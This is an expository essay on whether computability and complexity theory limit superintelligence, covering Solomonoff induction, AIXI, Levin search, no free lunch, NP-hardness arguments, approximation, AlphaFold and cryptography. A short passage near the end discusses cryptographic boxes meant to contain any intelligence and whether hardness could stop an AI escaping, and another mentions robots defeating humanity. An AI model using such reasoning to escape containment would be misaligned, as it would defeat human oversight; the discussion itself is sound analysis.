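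A more basic problem is that a Turing machine has unlimited time and memory, and a person does not. The essayist Gwern illustrates this in *Complexity no Bar to AI* with an ant that has billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks. That ant could perhaps understand human civilisation, but no real ant ever will, and most of the understanding would be in the notebooks anyway. A contributor to the online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* argues similarly that a limit on quantity becomes a limit on quality, because a finite mind can consider only some theories.

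A person doing one operation per second with pencil and paper would need about 32 years to do what a computer running at a billion operations per second does in one second. If a language model uses a trillion operations to produce a word, working out that word by hand would take about 32,000 years. Even after carrying out every step correctly, the person might not know why the model produced that word.

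Deutsch can answer that people could add hardware to their brains until they kept up. But a person who matched a superintelligence would be a superintelligence, so he would be conceding that such minds are possible. His answer also doesn't show that people would keep up in practice, because processors are routinely added to data centres but not to brains.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Even if machines can surpass people only in speed and memory, they might surpass them enormously. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

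A mind running at a million times human speed would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds, a 40-year career's thinking in 21 minutes and a thousand years' thinking in under nine hours. It would be superhuman in any field where progress depends mainly on thinking, such as mathematics. The speed would help less in a field that depends on slow experiments, because a month-long experiment would still take a month, enough time for the mind to do about 83,000 years of thinking.

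Extra memory and hardware would also allow a collective form of intelligence. A million copies of one good researcher could do a million years of work in one year if they could divide it among themselves. They would gain much less on a problem where each step depends on the one before.

Speed can make up for a poor method on small problems, but not on large enough ones. Suppose the guessing-game player who tries the numbers one by one plays a million times faster than an opponent who halves the range. With a million numbers, she finishes, on average, in half the time he takes to ask one question, so she beats him. With 2⁶⁰ numbers, he needs 60 questions, which take one minute at one question per second. At a million questions per second, she needs about 18,000 years on average.

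This is why universality doesn't rule out quality superintelligence. Both players could follow the halving strategy, but only one has thought of it. Even if Deutsch is right that people could learn any method a machine discovers, a machine that kept discovering better methods first would still be far more intelligent in the sense that matters for reaching goals.

### Minds beyond Turing machines

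In 2012 the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann published an argument against superintelligence that starts from a more generous view of minds than Deutsch's. He objects that a standard Turing machine receives all its input at the start and forgets everything between runs, whereas minds interact with the world and keep developing with no fixed endpoint. He models them as an endless sequence of finite machines, each of which inherits something from the last. There need not be a program that can generate the sequence, so it may take in information that no program could compute.

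He and Jan van Leeuwen had shown that this model is equivalent to a Turing machine that receives "advice", extra information that depends only on how much input has arrived so far. With the right advice, such a machine can solve the halting problem. For each size of program and input, the advice identifies the case that runs longest before halting. The machine runs that case alongside the one being tested. If the tested case is still running when the other halts, it will never halt.

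But nobody knows a systematic way to get this advice. Wiedermann proves that there are infinitely many levels of such systems, each able to solve problems that the levels below cannot, but his proof gives no method for moving up a level. He proposes, but does not claim to prove, that human-level intelligence lies no higher than a level of unsolvability called Σ₂. A typical Σ₂ problem is determining whether a given program runs forever on at least one input. He argues that artificial minds face the same barrier because no computable growth in computing power could keep up with the Busy Beaver numbers.

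That comparison shows that we can't settle every halting question by running programs and waiting. But people have settled many of them in other ways. For example, the Busy Beaver collaboration proved that certain five-state machines run forever. Wiedermann uses "superintelligence" to mean the ability to solve problems that human minds could not solve even in principle. He expects future systems to solve the problems humans can solve, but much faster and more reliably, which would make them superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

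Wiedermann's negative conclusion is easier to reach without the assumption that minds go beyond Turing machines. If the stronger version of the Church–Turing thesis holds, brains and computers have the same outer limit. Neither could solve the halting problem, and given unlimited time and memory, a person could carry out any computation that a machine can. In chess, for example, a person with enough paper and enough centuries could work through every step of the best program by hand, but no human has had a realistic chance of beating the best programs in a game for about twenty years.

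## Is there a best possible general problem solver?

The guessing game has a best strategy, and mathematicians have looked for a similar strategy for learning and problem-solving in general. They have found several methods that are unbeatable in a precise sense, but each is either uncomputable or far too slow to use.

### Predicting with every program at once

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to predict how a sequence continues, now called Solomonoff induction. The sequence might be a weather record, with 1 for a rainy day and 0 for a dry one. The method considers every program that could be producing the record and gives a program of length l bits a weight of 2^−l. It discards the programs whose output disagrees with the record so far and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of the rest. Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic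 Complexity* (2000) presents the weight as the chance of producing the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit.

If it has rained every second day for months, a short program that repeats "01" forever fits the record. So does a program that repeats "01" until today and then prints only 1s, but it also has to specify when to switch. If that takes 10 more bits, the second program gets about a thousandth of the first one's weight.

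Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, proves a limit on how much worse the method can do than any forecaster in its weighted vote. A forecaster who gave probability p to what actually happened is penalised −log₂ p bits. If the vote gives a forecaster weight w, the vote's total penalty exceeds that forecaster's by at most −log₂ w bits, because the vote gives any record at least w times the probability that the forecaster gives it. Solomonoff induction's total penalty therefore exceeds that of a rival with a 100-bit program by at most about 100 bits, even over a million years of weather. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves that a rival can beat a version with an oracle on some data only to the extent that the rival had information about those data built in.

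No program can carry out Solomonoff induction, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable substitute can learn every computable pattern. For any program that makes predictions, we can build a sequence by always choosing the bit to which the program gives the lower probability. A simple rule generates this sequence, but the program never learns to predict it.

### How long must a good predictor be?

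In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, turned Putnam's argument into a statement about length. He gave predictors unlimited time and data, and counted a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stopped making mistakes.

1. The sequence that defeats a predictor needs only the predictor's own program and a few instructions for reversing its guesses. So every predictor fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than itself, where complexity means Kolmogorov complexity.
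2. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n.
3. A complexity of about n is also enough. Such a predictor runs all programs of up to n bits and follows one that matches the data. Some of those programs get stuck, so it needs to know how many of them never do. That number takes about n bits to write down.

A predictor for every sequence of complexity up to a million bits would fit in about 125 kilobytes, less than a typical photo, but finding it is hard. Legg also proved that any consistent formal system has a complexity threshold. For any level above the threshold, the system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level. He puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems. The proof resembles Chaitin's, with predictors in place of strings. Legg concludes that beyond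 some point, work on very general predictors has to be mainly experimental.

These results rule out a short master algorithm in the strictest sense, a small program that eventually learns every computable pattern, but not one that learns every pattern anyone is likely to meet. Legg describes a single short predictor that learns any sequence whose nth bit some program can reach in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, once n is large enough. He regards the sequences it misses as practically impossible to compute. The practical obstacle is that this predictor is far too slow. After 100 observations, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total for one guess.

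### No free lunch

Solomonoff induction favours short programs, but logic alone doesn't guarantee that short programs describe the world. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that without any such assumption, all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

For example, suppose three plots lie in a row, and two prospectors, Ada and Ben, each have time to dig two of them. Each plot either contains a nugget or doesn't, so there are eight possible worlds. Both start with plot 1. Ada thinks gold comes in seams, so if she finds a nugget she digs next door in plot 2, and if not she digs plot 3. Ben does the opposite.

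| Plots 1, 2 and 3 (1 = nugget) | Ada finds | Ben finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 1 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **8** |

Ada and Ben tie because the table treats all eight worlds as equally likely. In that case a nugget in plot 1 says nothing about the other plots, and any plot they choose next has a 50% chance of containing gold. (The theorem counts only new plots. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert notes that it concerns methods that never search the same point twice.)

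Now suppose that gold does come in seams, so the worlds 0 1 0 and 1 0 1 never occur. Ada finds 7 nuggets across the remaining six worlds, and Ben finds 5. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that a tie is guaranteed for a set of equally likely worlds exactly when shuffling the plots of any world in the set always produces a world in the set. The six seam worlds fail this test, because shuffling 1 1 0 can give 1 0 1, which is not in the set. Igel and Toussaint think the kinds of problems people face in practice are unlikely to pass. When the places to search form a continuous range, such as the possible temperatures of an oven, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the theorem fails except in a few extreme cases.

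Wolpert had proved a similar theorem about learning in 1996. Any method of sorting examples into two classes, whether it is the best neural network or a coin toss, gets 50% of unseen examples right on average over all possible ways of labelling them.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that treating all datasets as equally likely amounts to assuming that the data have no patterns. Of all files of a given length, fewer than one in 10²⁹ can be produced by a program at least 100 bits shorter than the file. Real data do have patterns, which let Goldblum and colleagues use trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets far below the size that random labels would need.

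They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns even outside the field they were designed for. They rearranged tables of data, such as airline delays, into images, and networks designed for vision still learned to make good predictions from them. The language model GPT-3 gave much higher probability to number sequences with simple rules, and even untrained language models with random settings were somewhat biased towards simplicity.

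This evidence suggests that the theorem's assumption is false of the data people work with, though it doesn't refute the theorem itself. But people usually collect and label data because they expect to find a pattern, so these datasets may be simpler than the world in general. The evidence also doesn't show how much of the world's structure a better learner could still find. Still, anyone who argues that no free lunch rules out general intelligence would have to show that our world is as patternless as the full table of eight, and human intelligence would be useless in such a world too.

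### A formula for intelligence

In 2000 Hutter extended Solomonoff induction, which only makes predictions, to an agent called AIXI that chooses actions. At each step AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in and weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits everything observed so far. It then calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action and takes the first step of the best one.

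Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used the same ingredients to define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game, a maze or a stock market. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. An agent's intelligence is the sum (Σ) of its expected rewards in all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

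The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue fails in far simpler ones. A program that merely keeps statistics on which actions have earned reward scores higher, because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

On this measure, the maximum intelligence is AIXI's score. No computable agent reaches it, but Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that computable agents can get arbitrarily close. In their version of the measure, rewards in the distant future count for very little, so an agent can get close to the maximum by copying AIXI's first k actions from a table, whatever it does afterwards. The table exists in the same sense as a table of answers to a finite list of halting questions, but nobody knows how to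 fill it in. If the agent can receive ten different signals at each step, a table for 100 steps needs about 10⁹⁹ entries.

A companion paper, *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), shows that AIXI is harder to compute than ideal compression. An endless search eventually settles on the shortest version of a file, but no such search settles on AIXI's actions. One can, however, settle on the actions of an agent whose expected reward falls short of AIXI's by an arbitrarily small margin.

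So there is a ceiling, but the formula doesn't show how far below it people are. Legg and Hutter say it is hard to know how well a human would score, and wonder whether some machine learning algorithms might do better, since human brains are specialised for processing human senses. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that turning the definition into a practical test isn't straightforward, because a computer can only approach the true score gradually. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also treats AIXI as the upper bound on intelligence, and says the "big crux" is that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable.

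### The choice of language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or more formally on which universal Turing machine runs it. The choice of language matters little for compression and prediction, because a translator between two languages has a fixed length, so switching changes every Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no similar guarantee that the choice will matter little.

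They construct an environment in which the first action determines all later rewards. The action AIXI would choose leads to "hell", where the reward is always 0, and any other action leads to "heaven", where it is always 1. Suppose we choose a language in which this environment is so simple that it gets 99.9% of the total weight, and all the usual environments share the remaining 0.1%. On the new measure, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

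The same change would hardly hurt a predictor. Because each environment keeps a thousandth of its old weight, a predictor using the new weights would lose at most about 10 bits in total. Predictors can recover from bad assumptions because the data keep correcting them. An agent may be unable to recover, either because its first mistake was irreversible or because its assumptions keep it from trying anything else. Leike and Hutter show that a badly chosen language can make AIXI give so much weight to hell that it never explores, and its score on the original measure then falls almost to the minimum.

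The choice of language can bring any computable agent close to the top of the ranking, even one that does nothing. Leike and Hutter also prove that an agent that does better than another in some environment does worse in a different one, so the ranking always depends on the weights.

This considerably weakens the measure as an objective ranking. For any fixed language, intelligence still has a maximum that no computable agent reaches. But we can't say that one agent is more intelligent than another without choosing a language, and AIXI is the best agent only by the standard built into it. Leike and Hutter call the languages in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. We could require a short translator to some standard language, but choosing that language raises the same problem. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025)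 rejects the appeal to simplicity altogether, though it welcomes the idea of judging intelligence by performance in many environments.

The measure is like an exam, whose scores mean something once someone has chosen the questions. If the questions reflect the problems people care about, the measure is good enough for most purposes, but it is a poor basis for claims about the best possible mind.

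One remedy for AIXI's bad behaviour is to make it explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were true. But exploration can be disastrous in a world with traps. Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent that eventually behaves well on average in every computable environment, but it has to try actions that, by its own beliefs, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

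### Optimal up to a constant

AIXI ignores the amount of computation required. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a general method that takes computing time into account, for problems whose answers are easy to check. This method, Levin search, runs all programs at once, giving a program of length l a fraction 2^−l of the computing time, and checks everything they output until it finds a correct answer. If some program of length l solves the problem, Levin search takes at most 2^l times as long as running that program and checking its answer.

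For a given program, the factor 2^l doesn't grow with the size of the problem. So however large the problem, Levin search is slower than any given method, including methods nobody has discovered, by at most a constant factor. But for a solution program of 100 bits, or about 12 characters of text, that factor is 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰. If the program takes a millionth of a second to run, Levin search could take 40 quadrillion years.

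Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaced the enormous factor with 5 and extended the method to problems whose answers are hard to check. His algorithm starts from any program or exact specification that defines the problem, and divides its time between three tasks:

1. It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs, looking for a proof that some program always gives the right answer within a stated time limit.
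2. It spends another 10% working out those time limits for the case at hand, to find out which proven program is fastest.
3. It spends the remaining 80% running the fastest program found so far.

If t is the proven time limit of the best such program, Hutter's algorithm finishes within 5t, plus a multiple of the time it takes to calculate t, plus a constant. Suppose a much faster way of multiplying large tables of numbers exists, and someone could prove that it works. Hutter's algorithm would already be within a factor of about 5 of its speed for large enough tables, even though nobody has discovered the faster method.

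The difficulty is how large "large enough" is. The constant roughly doubles with every bit in the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, it is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. Hutter himself calls his constants "tremendous". An earlier design of his, a version of AIXI with limits on its resources, has the same weakness. It outperforms any other agent limited to time t and space l, but needs time of order t × 2^l to do so. (Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself, also relies on searching for proofs.)

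"Optimal up to a constant" therefore leaves room for enormous improvements. A system that has already found and stored the 100-bit program can solve the next case up to 10³⁰ times faster than Levin search. Background knowledge, such as useful routines built into the programming language, also helps. If it shortens the solution from 100 bits to 20, the factor falls from 10³⁰ to about a million, and the search takes one second instead of 40 quadrillion years. Much of what people call intelligence consists of finding good candidates early, and in these theorems the speedup from doing so only changes the constant.

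### Problems with no fastest program

Some problems have no fastest program, even if we ignore constant factors. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that for any computable amount of speedup, there is a computable function such that for every program that computes it, another program is faster by that amount on all but finitely many inputs. If the speedup is exponential, then where the first program takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps on one of these inputs, the second takes at most 100. A third program beats the second by the same margin, and so on.

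A system working on such a function could in principle keep finding faster programs forever, so there is no ceiling on this kind of improvement. But no program can list all of the improvements. Hutter's algorithm doesn't contradict the theorem, because its speed guarantee covers only programs that can be proved correct and proved to run within a time limit, and the improvements eventually include programs for which no such proof exists.

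Blum's functions are artificial, designed so that any program that would have been too fast gives a wrong answer somewhere. No problem posed for other reasons is known to allow such extreme speedups. Levin search also rules them out for a large class of practical problems. For example, a computer can quickly check whether a proposed delivery route is shorter than 100 kilometres. If such a route exists, no method can find one faster than Levin search by more than a constant factor, apart from the time spent on checking.

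## Do hard problems make large gains in capability impossible?

Levin search is as fast as the best possible program up to a constant factor, but that helps little when even the best possible program is slow. This seems to be the case for many useful problems, such as planning delivery routes and laying out computer chips. Some people conclude that a superintelligence would solve only slightly larger versions of these problems than we can, and so could not be much more capable than we are.

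### The argument from hardness

The science fiction writer Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, argues that interesting real-world problems get disproportionately harder as they grow. His main example is chemistry, where modelling a molecule exactly means solving the Schrödinger equation. This takes so much computation for more than a few electrons that chemists use approximations instead. The fastest and least accurate of these take about n² steps for a molecule of size n. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, yet computational chemistry is still hard.

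If the computation a method needs grows with the square of the number of particles, a trillion times more computing power lets it handle systems with a million times more particles. If the computation doubles with each added particle, the same increase allows only about 40 more particles. Naam suspects that designing minds is similarly hard and bases a model of shrinking gains on this. He offers no proof, though some researchers have since tried to prove that learning to behave like a person is intractable.

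Keith Adams generalizes this argument in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026). He says that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence because the word has no technical definition, whereas "hardness" has one, and hardness results apply to any solver. He concludes that hard problems would constrain a superintelligence just as they constrain people, and that engineers could build stronger constraints on purpose, as cryptographers do when they design codes. Pebblebed, an investment firm, published the essay, which opposes drastic restrictions on AI, so readers may want to check its reasoning carefully.

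The novelist William Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, replied to Naam that the question resembles the Drake equation for alien civilisations, a chain of factors whose values nobody knows precisely. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern tries to write out the whole chain for the argument from hardness:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or worse.
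2. Such tasks can be solved only when they are small.
3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than other agents can.
4. Solving a slightly larger case brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will make little difference.
7. If each AI makes little difference, so do all of them together.
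8. So AI as a whole will make little difference.

The arithmetic behind this argument is striking. Suppose a computer can just manage a problem of size 100, and its owner replaces it with one that is a million times faster:

| Steps needed | Largest size before | Largest size after |
|---|---|---|
| n | 100 | 100,000,000 |
| n² | 100 | 100,000 |
| n³ | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1.1ⁿ | 100 | 245 |
| 2ⁿ | 100 | 120 |

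If solving a problem of size n takes n³ steps, a million times more computing multiplies the largest size we can solve by 100. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, each millionfold increase adds only about 20 to that size, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A better algorithm may need fewer steps, but if P differs from NP, every algorithm for an NP-hard problem becomes impractical once the problem is large enough.

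### What mathematicians have proved

Some problems provably take exponential time. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. It states that programs given substantially more time can solve problems that programs given less time cannot.

The proof adds a time limit to Contrary, the program from Turing's argument. Given the text of a program P, n symbols long, the new program runs P on P's own text for up to 2ⁿ steps. If P finishes in that time, the new program gives a different answer from P. Now suppose another program always gives the same answers as the new one but never takes more than n³ steps. Given that program's text, the new program has time to run it to the end, since 2ⁿ exceeds n³ for every n above 9, and then gives a different answer. So no such program can exist, and the same reasoning works for any other fixed power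 of n.

Hartmanis and Stearns's problem is artificial, but some natural ones are just as hard. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved this for chess on an n × n board with correspondingly more pieces. Any program that correctly determines, for every position, whether White can force a win must take exponential time, even if P equals NP.

Aaronson points out that mathematicians have proved some problems need more than polynomial time, but none of those problems is in NP. Satisfiability (SAT) asks whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes the formula true. SAT is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem in NP, yet nobody has proved that an ordinary computer needs even n² steps to solve it.

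Most experts still believe that P differs from NP. In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson compares the chance that they are equal to the chance that a 500-foot marmoset from Venus will eat him tomorrow. A commenter objected that the only evidence is that many people have failed to find a fast algorithm. Aaronson answered that a fast algorithm would upset much else he thinks he understands. He also noted that P certainly differs from EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. NP lies between them, so if P equals NP, then NP must differ from EXP, and it would be odd for NP to differ from only one of the two.

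Even if P and NP differ, the time it takes to solve an NP-hard problem need not grow like 2ⁿ. It could grow like n to the power log₂ n, which is faster than every fixed power of n but far slower than 2ⁿ. At n = 1,000, this is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the stronger claim that SAT needs exponential time even when each condition in the formula involves only three variables. If OpenAI's announced disproof is right, some algorithm solves these formulas in fewer than 1.1ⁿ steps once n is large enough, another does so in fewer than 1.001ⁿ, and so on for every base above 1, though P and NP could still differ.

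### People face the same limits

Aaronson writes that when complexity theorists call a problem intractable, they generally mean that it seems at least as hard for people as for computers. For example, computers are bad at finding the prime factors of enormous numbers, and people are worse. So anyone who argues that hardness limits machines has to explain why it would hold them near the human level in particular.

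Suppose a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps to solve. In a day, a person who does one step per second can solve a case of size 16, while a data centre that does a billion billion steps per second can solve one of size 76. Whether that difference is large depends on the problem, but it would matter to a delivery company planning routes.

Chess is a more direct counterexample. Its general version is provably harder than anything in P, yet machines play standard chess far better than any human. They can do this because the standard board has a fixed size and because a machine only has to make better moves than its opponent, not perfect ones. *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes how Nathan Myhrvold, formerly of Microsoft, argued that people who work on computationally hard problems, including mathematicians, would never run out of work. He also cited superhuman chess and Go programs as AI's most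 impressive achievements, even though those games are computationally hard in the same way.

In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson argues that if P ≠ NP, this limits ordinary computers and plausibly brains too, so it is no evidence about which will do better. To defeat humanity, robots would need better rules of thumb than ours, but these could be imperfect and wouldn't have to solve every NP problem quickly. In his answers to the poll, Aaronson says P ≠ NP suggests only that machines, like us, would have no general-purpose method for automating mathematical discovery. He calls it a common misunderstanding that P ≠ NP means computers can never replace mathematicians.

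This reply means people aren't guaranteed to keep up with machines, but it doesn't show that machines will get far ahead. Whether they do depends on how hard the problems people care about actually are.

### Hard cases and typical cases

NP-hardness concerns the time needed to solve the hardest inputs of a given size. In 2006 a team that included the mathematician William Cook found the shortest tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. For this tour, the number of steps needed by the n² × 2ⁿ method has nearly 26,000 digits. The team's program used about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines.

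It avoided checking most of the tours by calculating lower limits on their length. A tour must enter and leave every point, so it can't be shorter than half the total length of every point's two shortest connections. Adding further rules that every tour obeys raises this limit. If the limit for a group of tours is above the length of a tour already found, the program can discard the group. Once it has ruled out every shorter tour, the best one found must be optimal.

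The number of points is a poor guide to how hard such a problem is. University of Waterloo's *XIA16928* lists a 16,928-point problem as open, although it has less than a fifth as many points. The best known tour has length 52,850, and no tour can be shorter than 52,838. University of Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances* shows a similar gap, 0.024%, for a tour of 71,009 places in China. According to University of Waterloo's *TSP Test Data*, an optimal tour of 100,000 points that trace the Mona Lisa would set a new record.

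Engineers have had even more success with SAT. Programs that solve it, called SAT solvers, help to check computer security and prove theorems. The formulas they work on usually consist of many clauses, each requiring at least one of a few conditions to hold. Trying every combination of values is infeasible for a formula with even a few hundred variables. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes results from 2012 in which a solver handled a planning problem with 926,857 variables and 11.3 million clauses. A specialised planner solved one with almost 20 million variables and 70 million clauses, without undoing any choices.

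Yet small formulas can be too hard for the same kind of solver. Anyone can see that 1,001 pigeons don't fit into 1,000 holes if each hole holds at most one. Aaronson explains that standard solvers, given this problem as a SAT formula, try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps because they have no way to count the pigeons. A method that can count solves the problem easily. In 2011, he thought people were vastly better than computers at noticing overall patterns like this one. The proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 suggest that people have lost much of that advantage.

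Aaronson notes that real problems often have symmetries or other structure that makes them easier. He adds that people abandon many lines of thought before reaching a hard problem, because they sense that the search would be hopeless. But he warns that asking for the *best* solution often leads people to the hard cases.

Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, concludes that two problems can both be among the hardest in NP even though only one of them is easy on most of the cases that arise in practice. Calculating an algorithm's average performance doesn't settle whether a problem is easy in practice, because nobody can describe precisely which cases will arise. Knowing that a problem is NP-hard is still useful, because it gives an engineer reason to look for structure in the cases at hand rather than expect a fast method that always works.

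### Nearly the best answer

A driver who wants a short route doesn't need the shortest one. In 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, and the University of Waterloo's *World TSP* reports a proof that it is at most 0.076% longer than the best possible tour. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives a figure of 0.0474% for the best tour found by 2007. That tour is about 7.5 million kilometres long, so a perfect solver could shorten it by at most about 3,600 kilometres.

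The example shows that a problem can be hard and still have good solutions within reach. It also gives reason to doubt that a superintelligence would transform route planning, since existing programs already come within 0.05 per cent of the limit. Little room for improvement remains because the task is easy to do well.

Approximation isn't always this easy. Suppose every clause in a SAT formula involves three different variables and needs at least one of its three conditions to hold. If we set each variable by tossing a coin, a clause fails only when all three conditions fail, so on average we satisfy seven-eighths of the clauses. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above seven-eighths is NP-hard, even when some choice of values satisfies every clause. If P and NP differ, every fast method does hardly better than coin tosses on some formulas. OpenAI's proof of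 the Unique Games Conjecture, if correct, establishes limits of this kind for many more problems.

For routes on a flat map, by contrast, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently found methods in the 1990s that guarantee a tour within any chosen percentage of the shortest, in time bounded by a fixed power of the number of points. This problem is NP-hard, yet it can be approximated as closely as anyone likes, while another NP-hard problem allows almost no improvement on chance in the worst case. Håstad's theorem doesn't show how often such bad cases occur, and SAT solvers routinely find choices that satisfy every clause of very large practical formulas.

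Naam's own example of a self-improving organisation shows how far approximation can go. Intel, he writes, uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help design the next generation. Performance has kept doubling at a roughly constant rate, which Naam presents as evidence against a sudden takeoff. But twenty doublings multiply performance by about a million. Chip designers achieved gains on that scale using rules of thumb for layout problems they couldn't solve exactly.

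### Proteins

Naam listed protein folding among the problems that had resisted decades of growth in computing. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. A much simplified model treats the chain as a string of beads on a grid. Some beads avoid water and some don't, and the best fold brings as many of the water-avoiding beads together as possible. In 1998, one team proved that finding the best fold in this model is NP-hard on flat grids, and another proved the same for three-dimensional grids.

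In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 entered a blind test in which programs predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of the laboratory measurements. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

AlphaFold does not solve the NP-hard problem. That problem covers every possible string of beads, whereas living things make proteins that evolution has selected, and a chain that couldn't reliably fold into its shape would usually be useless to the organism. AlphaFold also succeeds by using information that the bead problem leaves out, rather than searching for the best fold from physical principles alone. DeepMind trained it on well over 100,000 known structures, and it compares each protein with related ones from other species. Positions in the chain that tend to change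 together are probably close together in the folded shape.

The fact that proteins fold successfully in nature doesn't contradict the hardness result either. Aaronson (2005) surveys proposals for solving the hardest NP problems with physical systems, including soap bubbles and folding proteins. He suggests treating the presumed difficulty of these problems as something like a law of physics, comparable to the ban on faster-than-light signals. A protein built to encode a hard case would presumably get stuck in the wrong shape.

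People can also change a problem to avoid its hard parts. Gwern mentions warehouse robots that see poorly but navigate using white lines or barcodes on the floor. A more capable system would be better at noticing which problems it can avoid. Other parts of chemistry remain hard despite AlphaFold's success, and some lack a comparable collection of known answers to learn from.

### Where hardness does bind

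Cryptography depends on problems that are hard in nearly every case. A bank has to be able to choose a key quickly and be confident that the key it chose is safe, so it can't use a code that is unbreakable for only one key in a million. John Nash saw the connection between secrecy and computing time early on. According to Aaronson's *P=?NP* (2017), he all but formulated the P versus NP problem in a 1955 letter to the US National Security Agency.

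If there is no faster way to break a code than trying every key, greater intelligence won't break it. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. A computer a million times faster would still need about 11 million years, and the defender could cancel out that improvement by adding 20 bits to the key.

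Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut. Adams treats cryptography as the model for boxes that no intelligence could escape, but he acknowledges that P ≠ NP is unproved. Even a proof wouldn't show that codes are secure, because P ≠ NP guarantees only that some cases are hard, whereas codes need hard cases that people can produce on demand. The widely used RSA code relies on the difficulty of factoring, and there is strong evidence that factoring is not among the hardest problems in NP.

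Impagliazzo describes five worlds, any of which might be ours. He illustrates them with a story about a teacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate his brilliant pupil Gauss by setting a problem that Gauss can't solve. Grouse must be able to show the class the answer afterwards.

| World | What is true there | What happens to Gauss |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or nearly | He solves anything whose answer Grouse can check |
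| Heuristica | Hard cases exist, but finding them is hard too | Grouse has to search for a long time to find a problem that stumps him |
| Pessiland | It is easy to produce hard cases, but not together with their answers | He is stumped, but so is Grouse |
| Minicrypt | It is easy to produce hard cases together with their answers | Grouse stumps him and shows the answer |
| Cryptomania | Two people can also agree on a secret by talking in public | Grouse and another pupil agree on the answer in front of him |

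Practical codes are impossible in Algorithmica, Heuristica and Pessiland. In Minicrypt, people who already share a short key can send each other long secret messages. In Cryptomania, strangers can also communicate secretly, which is how a browser can protect a card number on its first visit to a shop's website. Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was the closest to our world, as far as anyone knew, but called the evidence "fragile at best". The public-key codes of 1995 depended on the difficulty of factoring and a few related problems, and Peter Shor had just shown that a quantum computer could solve them. Researchers have since developed replacements based on other problems. Recent lecture slides from the University of Amsterdam still present the five worlds as possibilities.

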